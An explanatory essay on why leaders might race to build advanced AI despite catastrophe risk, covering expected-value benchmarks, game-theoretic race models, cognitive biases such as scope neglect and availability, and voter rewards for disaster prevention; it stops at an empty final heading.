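# How leaders weigh AI race gains against catastrophe costs

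## What it means to give a catastrophe too little weight

Governments and companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide how fast to go. They can race to release more capable systems before a rival does, or hold back by testing for longer, delaying a release or pausing the work. The systems in question are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence, which would be far more capable than AGI.

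The race gain is what a state or company expects from being ahead in advanced AI, compared with being behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Donald Trump's line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as part of an American story about a race with China. At the extreme, the gain would be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Leaders weigh this gain against the catastrophe cost, which is the damage from a very large AI disaster, such as mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) connects the two by describing racing as involving a willingness to give up some safety for a competitive advantage. A laboratory that pulls ahead because its engineers are better, and tests as carefully as before, is not racing in that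 sense.

Underweighting a cost means giving it less influence on a decision than its probability and size warrant by the decision maker's own estimates. A leader who acts on a belief that the danger is tiny may be badly wrong without underweighting anything. Rendall and colleagues cite a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Officials who did so might be making a terrible mistake, or they might be making the right choice given their own beliefs and interests.

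### How the two stakes differ

People who suspect leaders of underweighting catastrophe point to several differences between the gains from racing and the costs of a catastrophe. The first is that the gains are easier to predict. A company can guess at how many customers a better model will win, but it has little basis for guessing whether the model will ever contribute to a catastrophe.

A catastrophe can also get too little weight because it is less salient, meaning that it comes to mind less readily and holds less attention. A rival's new model is in the news the same day, whereas nobody has yet seen a superintelligence escape control. Warnings have not made up for this, at least with the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) write in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about existential risk have produced no sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking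 about death. Leaders get briefings that the public does not, so the finding may not apply to them.

The gains and the catastrophe may also come at different times. A smoker enjoys the cigarette within minutes and falls ill decades later, if at all. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that the four-year American presidential cycle can favour short-term decisions that go against the country's long-term interest.

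Attribution is whether people can trace an outcome to a particular leader and credit or blame them for it. A mayor is more likely to get credit for opening a new bridge than for employing the inspectors who kept the old one standing. Gains and harms may also differ in how widely they are spread, as when a factory owner leaves out a filter and keeps all the savings while the whole town breathes the smoke.

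Some of these claims about AI could be false. A race gain might be doubtful and slow to arrive, and a disaster might come next year.

### The benchmark

To say that a leader gives catastrophe too little weight, one needs a standard for the right amount. Decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, offers one. On the usual view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* notes is open to dispute, an agent's beliefs and desires together settle what the agent chooses. With probabilities standing for the beliefs and values for the desires, restraint is the better choice when

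Δp × D > q × V

D is the damage a catastrophe would do, and V is how much more winning the race is worth than losing it, in the same units. Racing raises the actor's chance of winning by q. Δp is how much the chance of catastrophe would fall if this one actor held back.

Δp is the amount by which a state's own pause lowers the chance of catastrophe, not the whole chance, and the difference can decide whether pausing is worthwhile. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of what it built. A state that pauses avoids that danger and can still win, though less often. Suppose the two states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and there is little doubt about what it takes to build the technology. If the rival also pauses, the model's formulas imply that a state's own pause removes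 about 12 percentage points of catastrophe risk and gives up about 20 points of the chance of a safe win. Pausing is then worthwhile once D, the harm from a catastrophe, is about 1.6 times V, the value of winning. If the rival races, the same pause removes only 2.7 points of risk, because the rival will probably win and has its own 15% chance of losing control, while the sacrifice grows to about 24 points. D then has to be nearly nine times V for pausing to be worthwhile, even though the catastrophe would be just as bad.

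Δp can even fall to zero. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two rivals who would both suffer the same ruin, with the same probability, whichever of them deployed first. The expected loss from ruin is therefore the same in the winner's and the loser's payoffs. When Tan sets the two payoffs equal to find when a player would rush to deploy, this term cancels, and the size of the disaster no longer affects the decision. The result assumes that the rival will deploy anyway and no more safely. If a leader believes her own safety work is better than the rival's, Δp turns negative, and a larger D becomes a reason to race harder.

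### A worked example

These numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a leader values winning the race (V) at 1,000 and puts the harm from a catastrophe (D) at 10,000. If racing raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points, it is worth 10% of 1,000, or 100. If restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, it is worth 2% of 10,000, or 200. By the leader's own figures, restraint is worth twice as much as racing.

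Now suppose the disaster is some years away, and the delay halves the weight the leader gives it. The expected damage of 200 then feels like 100, the same as the gain from racing. Low salience reduces it by another fifth, to 80, so she races. She still estimates the chance of disaster at 2% and the damage at 10,000.

Neither effect alone would have changed the decision. The closer a decision is to begin with, the less underweighting it takes to change it, so a modest bias does harm only in close cases. With these stakes, the leader races only if the felt cost drops below half its proper size. If D were five times larger, the felt cost would have to drop below a tenth of its proper size.

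### When both stakes grow

More capable AI could raise both the prize and the danger. Suppose V and D both grow tenfold while the probabilities stay the same. A leader who feels both in proportion now weighs a gain of 1,000 against a loss of 2,000 and still holds back. The leader who had felt the loss as 80 against a gain of 100 now feels it as 800 against 1,000 and still races, so the bigger stakes neither correct her error nor make it worse.

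A leader's decision can change as the stakes grow if the felt weight of a catastrophe lags behind its size while the felt weight of the race gain keeps pace. Psychologists use the term scope neglect for concern that grows much more slowly than the number of people harmed, and *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises the possibility of testing decision makers for it where very large harms are at issue. Suppose the race gain starts at 100 and the catastrophe at 200, and the felt catastrophe grows only with the square root of its size. If both become ten times larger, the gain feels like 1,000 but the catastrophe feels like only about 632, so a leader who was right to hold back at the smaller scale would wrongly choose to race at the larger one. The switch comes when the stakes have grown fourfold and both sides feel like 400.

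| Case | Felt race gain | Felt catastrophe cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stakes, full weight | 100 | 200 | Restraint |
| Original stakes, catastrophe dulled by delay and low salience | 100 | 80 | Race |
| Tenfold stakes, both felt in proportion | 1,000 | 2,000 | Restraint |
| Tenfold stakes, only the catastrophe follows the square root | 1,000 | 632 | Race |
| Tenfold stakes, both follow the square root | 316 | 632 | Restraint |

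The square root is a convenient curve, and nobody has measured it in heads of government. The last row matters more than the curve's exact shape. If large numbers weaken a leader's response to the catastrophe and the prize equally, the ratio stays at two to one. The claim that leaders neglect catastrophe therefore requires something that weakens their response to the catastrophe more than their response to the prize. Global dominance is also large and abstract, so an experiment in which people barely distinguish a thousand deaths from a million is weak evidence about AI races unless the same people respond more fully to large gains.

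### Four leaders who all race

Four hypothetical leaders face the stakes of the worked example. Each sees a race gain of 100, counts the catastrophe as 80, and races. Each arrives at 80 in a different way.

A low estimate of the risk is enough to lead a leader to race. If a leader believes that restraint would remove 0.8 percentage points of risk instead of 2, the expected damage is 80, and the benchmark itself favors racing. Some experts would agree with such a leader. For the overall danger, Roussel and colleagues report median forecasts of human extinction of around 5%, along with surveys in which between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes about that bad. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one respondent said the top misconception is that catastrophe is impossible, while another answered that the current approach does not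 lead to general AI at all.

A leader with biased judgement accepts the 2% and the 10,000 but still feels only 80, because the disaster is hard to picture or too big to take in. This is underweighting in the strict sense. Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, warn that errors of judgement can undermine AI safety efforts. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, report that people choose poorly in a related problem, dividing resources to give humanity the best chance of surviving several dangers. A president deciding on AI may or may not err in the same way.

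A bias can also distort the estimate before a leader weighs it. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who have no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, but they argue that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. A leader who arrives at 0.8% in that way has misjudged the risk, even though he then gives the figure its full weight. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) mentions both errors, underestimating bad outcomes and underweighting them, in explaining why people leave themselves uninsured against large losses.

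The third leader prefers the present, so she applies a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a later outcome counts for less than the same outcome now. At 9.6% a year, a loss of 200 ten years away counts as 80 today, which is less than an immediate race gain of 100. If the gain were also ten years away, it would shrink to 40 and she would hold back, so the rate alone does not make her race. Whether she is making a mistake depends on whether she would stand by the rate on reflection. If she would, the half taken off for delay in the worked example reflects her preference, and only the last fifth was an error.

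Finally, the damage may fall on others. A leader who counts only the 40% of the damage that falls on his own country correctly multiplies 2% by 4,000 and gets 80. Tan shows the same gap between two rivals: each counts only its own ruin, while a planner who cared about both would count both, so even a player who takes its own ruin fully into account deploys too early from the planner's standpoint. Better evidence might change the mind of a leader with a low estimate, but not of one who already accepts the 2% and leaves out the harm to foreigners. To address that problem, Tan proposes a shared prize and making whoever deploys an unsafe system financially liable.

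### Why racing does not prove underweighting

An observer who sees only the decisions cannot tell these leaders apart, because the same choices can fit many combinations of preferences and expectations (Manski 2004, *Measuring Expectations*).

*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) illustrates why a person's choices may not reveal how likely they think an outcome is. Its example is a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological disease. The bets she accepts do not show whether she expects him to recover within the year, because money would be worth more to her if he were well, and a bet that pays out if he recovers may appeal to her for this reason alone. Mathematically, halving the probability of an outcome and doubling the value attached to it predicts the same choices. The statistician Leonard Savage knew of the problem and said he was "willing to live with it until something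 better comes along".

A leader's decision to race for AI does not by itself reveal how likely he thinks a catastrophe is. Credit for winning is worth a great deal to him if the world survives and nothing if it doesn't, so he may race because he is confident that the world will survive, or just because winning benefits him only if it does. An observer who assumes that catastrophe matters enormously to the leader will infer from his decision that he thinks it very unlikely. Another observer, who assumes that the leader cares little about what happens after he leaves office, can suppose that he thinks catastrophe is quite likely.

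Manski recommends asking people for their probabilities directly. Tsakas suggests inferring the belief indirectly, through a second event in which the person has no separate stake. Both methods are easier to use with survey respondents than with heads of government, because a president who told an interviewer that the risk was 2% would also be addressing voters, rivals and allies.

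## The view that rare and unseen disasters are felt too weakly

People often accept that a danger is serious and then do little about it. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, asked why this happens with climate change, which alarmed scientists far more than the public and its officials. She argued that people protect themselves when they are worried, and that statistics rarely worry them. In her account, people process risk in two ways. One is fast and automatic, and turns danger into fear by association, as when someone who has had food poisoning can no longer face oysters. The other applies rules such as those of probability, and people have to learn it and choose to use it. When the two disagree, fear or its absence usually determines how people respond. People can therefore reason at length about a delayed, abstract danger while feeling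 little fear of it.

Weber's evidence includes an experiment with two decks of cards. Every card in one deck paid $9, while in the other 45 cards paid $10 and five paid nothing, so the average was the same. Some participants drew practice cards from both decks until they felt they knew them, and only 24% of these chose the sure $9 when playing for real money. Other participants saw pie charts of the same odds, and 72% of them chose it. Weber argues that people who learn from experience give most weight to recent events, and a rare bad card probably hasn't come up recently. When one has just come up, they give it too much weight. A leader who has watched dozens of AI models come out without disaster is like the people drawing cards, except that her staff can also tell her the odds, and people who read about a small chance often give it too much weight.

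Weber expected people to stop neglecting climate change as the damage mounted, though perhaps too late. Some disasters don't allow even a late correction. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, contrasts them with the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource but can learn from the results and organise. He argues that societies misjudge and mismanage rare catastrophes partly because nobody can recall one and partly because mass death numbs concern. He adds that the threat of punishment does too little to deter those who create the risk. In his view, the inability to learn from experience is a better reason for precaution than uncertainty is.

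The public tends to worry more than experts about dangers it has lived through, but Wiener finds that experts worry more about rare global ones. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 AI experts put dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics among the five risks likely to do the most severe harm within five years.

### Availability

Availability is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, describes a study in which Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how often various causes of death occur. Participants thought accidents killed as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. They also ranked homicide above diabetes and stomach cancer. Researchers who later counted the deaths reported in two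 newspapers found the errors followed the coverage closely, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89. Newspapers may print what their readers already fear, so the correlations don't prove that coverage caused the errors.

People show the same habit outside the laboratory when they prepare for floods. Those living on flood plains turn down insurance even when the government subsidises it heavily, and they seem to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst they need to prepare for. Dams can raise the average yearly damage, because they stop the small floods and people then feel safe and build closer to the river. Yudkowsky expects people to underestimate the risk of human extinction for a similar reason, since nobody has ever seen it happen.

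Roy-Stang and Davies apply the point to the people who build and regulate AI. A team preparing a launch may fix the harms that come to mind immediately and never set safety goals broad enough to catch the others. Roy-Stang and Davies also worry that a long run of good results can mislead people. Yudkowsky gives the example of an investment that earns $10 with 98% probability and loses $1,000 with 2% probability. It loses about $10 a round on average, yet about two in three investors would get through 20 rounds without a loss and might well credit their own skill. People can learn to handle such bets, however. In a laboratory experiment that Roy-Stang and Davies cite, participants updated their beliefs about rare large losses roughly in line with probability theory, provided that no confusing information or incentives interfered.

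Availability can also exaggerate a danger. Roy-Stang and Davies note that a film about killer robots, or a run of headlines about extinction, could make AI seem more dangerous than it is. Yudkowsky complains about news stories that cite the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries. An AI catastrophe has no precedent, but most people can picture one, so availability can make a leader too calm or too frightened, depending on what she has been seeing and hearing.

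### Scope neglect

In the best-known demonstration of scope neglect, William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups of people how much extra tax they would pay for nets to keep birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The groups were told that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, and their average offers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues suggested that every group pictured much the same thing, an exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and chose an amount based on how that image made them feel. Each participant saw only one of the numbers, so nobody was directly comparing the value of 2,000 birds with that of 200,000.

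Concern for human lives can grow nearly as little with the size of the risk. In a study by Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell, raising the stated risk of death from chlorinated drinking water about 600-fold raised what people would pay about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. This curve is much flatter than the square root in the earlier worked example. With it, the leader in that example would switch from restraint to racing once the stakes had grown about 2.4 times, instead of four times.

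Payments are a poor measure of concern, though. A household that raised its offer in proportion to the risk would have had to offer about $2,300, which many could not have afforded however worried they were. People in the bird study may also have had a fixed sum in mind for "the environment" and offered it whatever the question. A president deciding whether to delay an AI system is not limited by a household budget or a fixed sum set aside for a cause.

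A more serious difficulty is Hannah Chang and Michel Pham's finding, reported by Roy-Stang and Davies, that people neglect scope more when a decision is close to them in time and personal involvement. Roy-Stang and Davies conclude that governments should secure commitments from AI laboratories well before a crisis. But in an AI race, the close and personal stake is usually the gain. If the finding holds for leaders, they may respond strongly to the prospect of winning but hardly notice whether the prize is large or enormous, and they may judge the size of a remote catastrophe better. If both stakes grew, leaders would then lean more towards restraint.

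### Numbing and the identified victim

Numbing means that people feel less about each additional death as the number of victims grows. Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate their support for buying airport safety equipment on a scale from 0 to 20. Average support was 10.4 when the equipment would save 150 lives, but 13.6 when it would save 98% of 150 lives, which is three fewer people. The researchers' explanation was that saving 150 lives sounds vaguely good, whereas saving 98% is clearly close to the best possible result.

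Yudkowsky also cites work by David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues suggesting that people's emotional response to deaths follows a roughly logarithmic scale, so the step from a thousand deaths to ten thousand feels as large as the step from a million to ten million. The airport study suggests that this might apply less to extinction, because extinction can be expressed as a percentage. People may respond more strongly to "everyone dies" than to "eight billion people die".

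People are also said to feel more for a victim they can identify than for a statistical one. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid participants five dollars for completing a survey and then invited them to give some of it to a charity. In one of their experiments, people who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38, while those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, so the statistics seem to have weakened the appeal of her story.

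If leaders respond in the same way, they will be less inclined to pause AI development. A pause would harm some people they can meet, such as engineers whose project is shelved or a patient hoping for a drug that AI might help to find. The people whom the pause might save are anonymous and would never learn that they had been in danger. But when Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the experiment with about a thousand people in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, they found no support for the effect.

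### How people judge extinction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) examined whether people see human extinction as a different kind of disaster or just as a larger number of deaths. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, asking British and American participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants then said whether the step from the first outcome to the second was worse than the step from the second to the third. Parfit thought the second step was far worse, because it also prevents all future generations. Fewer than a quarter of the American participants agreed.

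The answers shifted when the researchers changed the question. Nearly half of participants thought the step to extinction was the worse one when the victims were zebras, or when the catastrophe sterilised people without killing them. About half thought so when told to consider the long-term consequences, and about three quarters did when they read that survivors would go on to build a far better world. Most people seem to have been thinking about the immediate deaths rather than the lost future.

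Only some of this is evidence of error. Someone who cares about people alive today and gives little thought to unborn generations can rank the first step as worse without contradiction. The promise of a wonderful future gave participants a new reason to change their minds. The reminder about long-term consequences is better evidence of underweighting, because it drew attention to something participants could have worked out for themselves. Likewise, a leader who has never thought past the death toll may be leaving out something she would count if her advisers raised it.

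### Why an unprecedented disaster is the hardest case

When a rival releases a stronger model, a chief executive can have his engineers try it before lunch, and he remembers the customers who left after the last such release. If the rival also announces that its revenue has doubled, he understands what that means because he reads revenue figures every week. A catastrophe caused by superintelligence has no date, no precedent and no identifiable victims, and its scale is beyond anything in his reports. Availability, scope neglect and numbing could all weaken his reaction to the catastrophe, but they would barely affect his reaction to the rival's model.

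The contrast is weaker for a head of government seeking a decisive strategic advantage, because such an advantage has no precedent either. The psychological argument therefore applies better to a company competing for next year's customers than to a state seeking global dominance.

A large prize may also make the danger feel smaller. Yudkowsky describes experiments by Melissa Finucane and colleagues, who gave people information about either the benefits or the risks of technologies such as nuclear power. Information that made a technology seem more beneficial also made it seem less risky, even though it contained nothing about risk, and the link was stronger when people had to answer quickly. Yoav Ganzach found a similar pattern among financial analysts, who expected unfamiliar stocks they liked to be both profitable and safe, but expected higher returns to come with higher risk when they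 knew the stocks. Yudkowsky recalls making this mistake himself when he expected more benefit from AI than from any other technology and felt no anxiety about it.

Worry about a rival may also crowd out worry about a catastrophe. Weber reports an experiment in which Argentine farmers rated their concerns before and after seeing a forecast of bad weather. Their worry about the climate rose, but their worry about politics fell, although nothing political had changed. She also found that farmers concerned about global warming tended to take one protective step, such as irrigating, and then stop, as though that step had dealt with the worry. A leader might likewise stop after setting up a single safety institute.

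### From survey respondents to heads of government

In 2008 Yudkowsky told sceptical readers that researchers had already tried the obvious changes to these experiments and that the results had held up. Psychologists have since become less confident in some of their field's findings. Roy-Stang and Davies note failed replications in related research on social priming (the claim that subtle social cues unconsciously change behaviour) and controversy over the claim that willpower runs down with use.

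Scope neglect has appeared in several settings. Toronto residents said they would pay only a little more to clean up all the polluted lakes in Ontario than to clean up those in one region, and people in four western American states said they would pay just 28% more to protect 57 wilderness areas than to protect one. Jonathan Baron and Joshua Greene found that saving ten times as many lives made no difference to participants' answers. But the bird, lake, wilderness and water studies asked people what they would pay without requiring them to pay it. The card experiment used real money, and the flood plain research concerned insurance that people could have bought.

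Heads of government also have time, advisers and a lot at stake, all of which can reduce errors. One famous test describes a politically active woman called Linda and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. The second cannot be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Roy-Stang and Davies report that 58% of participants in a replication got this wrong. The figure fell to 33% with small payments for correct answers, and was 17% among people who could discuss the question with two others. However, the Linda question has a right answer that someone in the group can point out, and nobody can settle the probability of an AI catastrophe that way.

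Expertise does not always help either. Yudkowsky cites a study in which seven internationally known engineers estimated how high an embankment would have to be before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range they thought had an even chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) accuses well-qualified commentators on AI of forgetting the simple rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

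The psychological findings apply to a president only if she decides by feeling even when she has her staff's estimates, and if the bias affects how she weighs the catastrophe more than how she weighs the prize. Weber's account casts some doubt on the first condition, since she expects people with scientific training to rely more on analysis, and advisers often have such training. Roy-Stang and Davies suggest how a bias might persist despite these advisers. Officials have to choose which dangers to analyse, so the president never hears about a danger that nobody thinks of. Roy-Stang and Davies ran no experiments themselves, but they propose tests with policymakers and developers. Experiments on politicians are more direct evidence on this question than experiments about birds or bank tellers.

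A leader who feels the danger of a disaster strongly enough may still ignore warnings about it. *Cassandra's Curse* (Colo 2022) models people who each contribute to a shared harm, such as pollution, and an expert who cares about everyone's welfare but cannot prove what he knows. The expert wants each person to cut back more than is in that person's own interest, so he has a motive to exaggerate. When there are many contributors or the damage is mild, they ignore his reports and act on their prior beliefs. This result fits climate change, which has billions of polluters, better than an AI race, which involves a few laboratories and governments and could end in catastrophe.

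## The view that leaders see the danger and are still rewarded for racing

A leader may judge the danger of a catastrophe correctly, take it seriously, and still race because racing serves her better than holding back. Her restraint may protect nobody if her rival will go ahead whatever she does, and even if it prevents a disaster, voters may never learn that it did. On this view, leaders in the race already know the danger, so better information about it would do little to slow them.

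### How the cost of a catastrophe cancels

Tan's result that the size of a shared disaster can stop mattering takes only a few lines to derive. Two rivals are both ready to deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first has a safe system with probability s, and otherwise causes a catastrophe that costs each of them D. If the system is safe, the winner gets V and the loser gets nothing. Leaving aside the cost of building the system, a leader compares two payoffs:

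Deploy first: s × V − (1 − s) × D

Let the rival deploy first: −(1 − s) × D

The term containing D is the same in both lines, so the advantage of going first is just s × V.

Suppose a leader values winning at V = 1,000, would lose D = 10,000 in a catastrophe, and has a system with a 90% chance of being safe. If she deploys first, she expects to gain 900 from winning and lose 1,000 from the risk of catastrophe, a net loss of 100. If she lets the rival go first, she expects to lose 1,000. She therefore deploys, although both sides would be better off if neither did. If D doubles, she expects to lose 1,100 by deploying and 2,000 by waiting, so going first is still better by 900.

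Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the cases in which rivals deploy despite an expected loss. This region widens as D grows. When D is 10,000, deploying at 90% safety brings an expected loss for any prize below about 1,111. When D is 20,000, that threshold rises to about 2,222, but the rivals still race for prizes below it. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country keeps the peace by not attacking. The cost of war therefore counts only against attacking, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

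Tan's rivals have a Δp of zero, but a real leader's Δp might be small rather than zero. In the earlier worked example, raising the chance of winning by 10 percentage points was worth 100. The table shows the value of restraint for comparison.

| Own contribution to risk (Δp) | Value of restraint if D = 10,000 | Choice | Value of restraint if D = 100,000 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Race | 0 | Race |
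| 0.5% | 50 | Race | 500 | Restraint |
| 2% | 200 | Restraint | 2,000 | Restraint |

With a D of 10,000, the leader switches to restraint once Δp passes 1%. The size of the disaster matters unless Δp is zero. At a Δp of 0.5%, she races, but she would stop if the disaster were more than twice as bad and the prize stayed the same. If both grew tenfold, she would still race, because the expected loss of 500 would be smaller than the prize of 1,000.

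### When restraint changes little

The argument depends on leaders believing that their own restraint would change little. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sums up the usual version of this belief as "if we don't build it, then they will". The belief is most plausible when the rival is close behind and no more careful.

A leader who is two years ahead could spend an extra six months on safety and still go first. Tan's model doesn't cover this case. In the model, the chance of safety rises with the time spent on research, but Tan compares going first and going second at the same moment, so holding back adds no research time. Tan accepts that a leader with reliable evidence of a long lead could put safety first. The danger would return near the end of the race, when a country that saw its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

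Restraint also reduces risk more if each new system adds its own risk. Suppose two laboratories each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster. If one stops, the chance of at least one disaster falls from just under 4% to 2%, whoever wins the race. Tan's model excludes this case because its game ends at the first deployment.

The rival's response may matter more than either of these. In 2025, Lisa Abraham and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organisation, modelled the race as a choice between cooperating and defecting. Tan reports that they found mutual restraint can be stable once the harm from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, exceeds the advantage of being first. A large enough D therefore does deter their players. Tan replies that their model describes the period before a race begins, whereas rivals already racing take each other's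 acceleration as given.

Which model fits the United States and China depends on whether either government would slow down if the other did. If each races only because it correctly expects the other to race, a mutual promise to slow down could lead both to do so, provided both believed it.

### Rivals, information and recklessness

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), describes an early model of an AI race that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In the model, each team starts with some level of ability and gives up some performance to make its system safer. The team with the best remaining performance wins, and the chance of disaster depends only on how safe its system is. When the teams are bitter enough rivals, the danger rises as they learn more about one another's abilities,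 because teams that find they are closely matched skimp on safety to get ahead.

Emery and colleagues question the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. When luck plays a large enough part in their model, public knowledge is often safer than secrecy, since teams that discover a wide gap between them compete less. The model also allows the loser's system to cause harm. The race becomes more dangerous as the overall risk depends more on the loser, partly because trailing teams take more risks and partly because each team leaves safety to the others.

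Players who fear a catastrophe far more than they want to win can still end up taking large risks. In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), each player chooses how loosely to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but the loosest restrictions any player chooses set the chance of catastrophe for everyone. A player who is stricter than the others becomes less competitive without making anyone safer, so all the players end up with equally loose restrictions. How loose those restrictions can be depends on the player who cares most about winning.

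In Polborn's numerical example, a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, as in the earlier worked example. If there are two players and a system 10% stronger than its rival wins 57% of the time, Polborn's formula gives a 7% chance of catastrophe, even in the safest outcome that neither player would want to depart from. If the same 10% edge wins 95% of the time, the chance rises to 42%. In the second case, with a V of 1,000 and a D of 10,000, each player would expect to lose about 3,900. Each would expect to gain 500 if both kept to completely safe restrictions.

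Unlike Tan's rivals, Polborn's players respond to the size of the catastrophe, because a player that is more reckless than the others increases the danger to itself. If the catastrophe becomes ten times worse and the prize stays the same, the 7% falls to 0.7%. If both grow tenfold, it stays at 7%.

Polborn later co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which models competing firms. Each firm divides limited resources between safety and speed, and putting more into speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first. When more firms share the same total resources, more goes into speed, and AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Beyond a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where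 she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm even if it had left the market, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

The same article offers an explanation for why company leaders warn about AI, call for regulation and keep building it. Rules binding every firm would let each slow down without falling behind. A firm can also improve matters alone if it convincingly commits to going slower, because its rivals then slow down too. The firm's Δp includes the risks its rivals no longer take.

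Polborn's two papers reach different results on how the number of rivals affects the danger. In the 2025 model, two is the most dangerous number, provided that the prize is small enough compared with the catastrophe. With ten players instead of two, the 7% falls to under 3%, because a little extra recklessness is less likely to beat nine rivals than one. In the 2026 model, more firms mean more danger. The difference may arise because restraint uses up scarce resources in the 2026 model but not in the 2025 one. AI companies must divide limited staff and computing power between speed and safety, so the 2026 model probably fits them better. A race between two governments is closer to the 2025 model, in which two rivals are more dangerous than many.

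All these models show that well-informed leaders could race into a disaster none of them wants, but they contain no evidence that actual leaders reason this way.

### Credit for a disaster that never happened

Suppose a president's pause lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 3%. If 100 presidents each ordered such a pause, 95 would have avoided catastrophe anyway, two would avoid it because of the pause, and three would suffer one despite it. Nobody could tell which two of the 97 were saved by the pause, so critics could tell all 97 that it was a waste and be wrong about only two. But everyone could see if a rival country had pulled ahead in the meantime.

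Voters seem to give little credit for preventing natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal spending with presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004. It separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood protection. It controlled for lasting differences between counties, national swings and how each county had voted last time. Raising relief from $1 to $10 a person over the three years before an election gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points in a county. The study estimated that an extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. It found no evidence that preparedness spending won votes.

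However, Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. These are averages, and further projects might have saved less. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent about $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. For every dollar of relief, it spent 28 cents on preparedness before the 1988 election but only 5 cents before the 2004 election, even counting fire department grants aimed mostly at terrorism.

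Voters ignored preparedness projects even when they began and finished within a single term. This suggests that delay alone doesn't explain their indifference, although a flood wall may not be needed until a later president is in office. Healy and Malhotra found a clearer pattern in who received the money, with voters rewarding relief paid to individuals but not collective relief such as clearing debris.

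A national lead in AI is also a collective benefit, unless it reaches voters as jobs or income. The study therefore supports the claim that leaders get little credit for prevention, but it is not evidence that voters would reward them for winning the race.

Voters may be willing to reward prevention if they hear about it. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69% would put disaster prevention ahead of relief, while 20% would put relief first. Participants also judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention won a governor 3.3 times as much extra support as spending more on relief. In state referendums, voters approved 82% of 11 measures on disaster preparedness, compared with 75% of similar measures on all subjects.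 But 11 is a small sample, and some of the votes came soon after a disaster.

The survey and the election results can both be right. Survey respondents were told what each governor had done, but real voters see rescue helicopters on television and hear little about drainage work. Gilens and colleagues suggest this lack of publicity as one reason prevention earned no votes in Healy and Malhotra's data.

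Politicians may misread the public as well. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, legislators typically think voters care more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. A president who publicised a pause in AI development might therefore get more credit than she expected. She would still have to convince voters that the danger was real, which is harder with AI than with floods.

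### Making the racer pay

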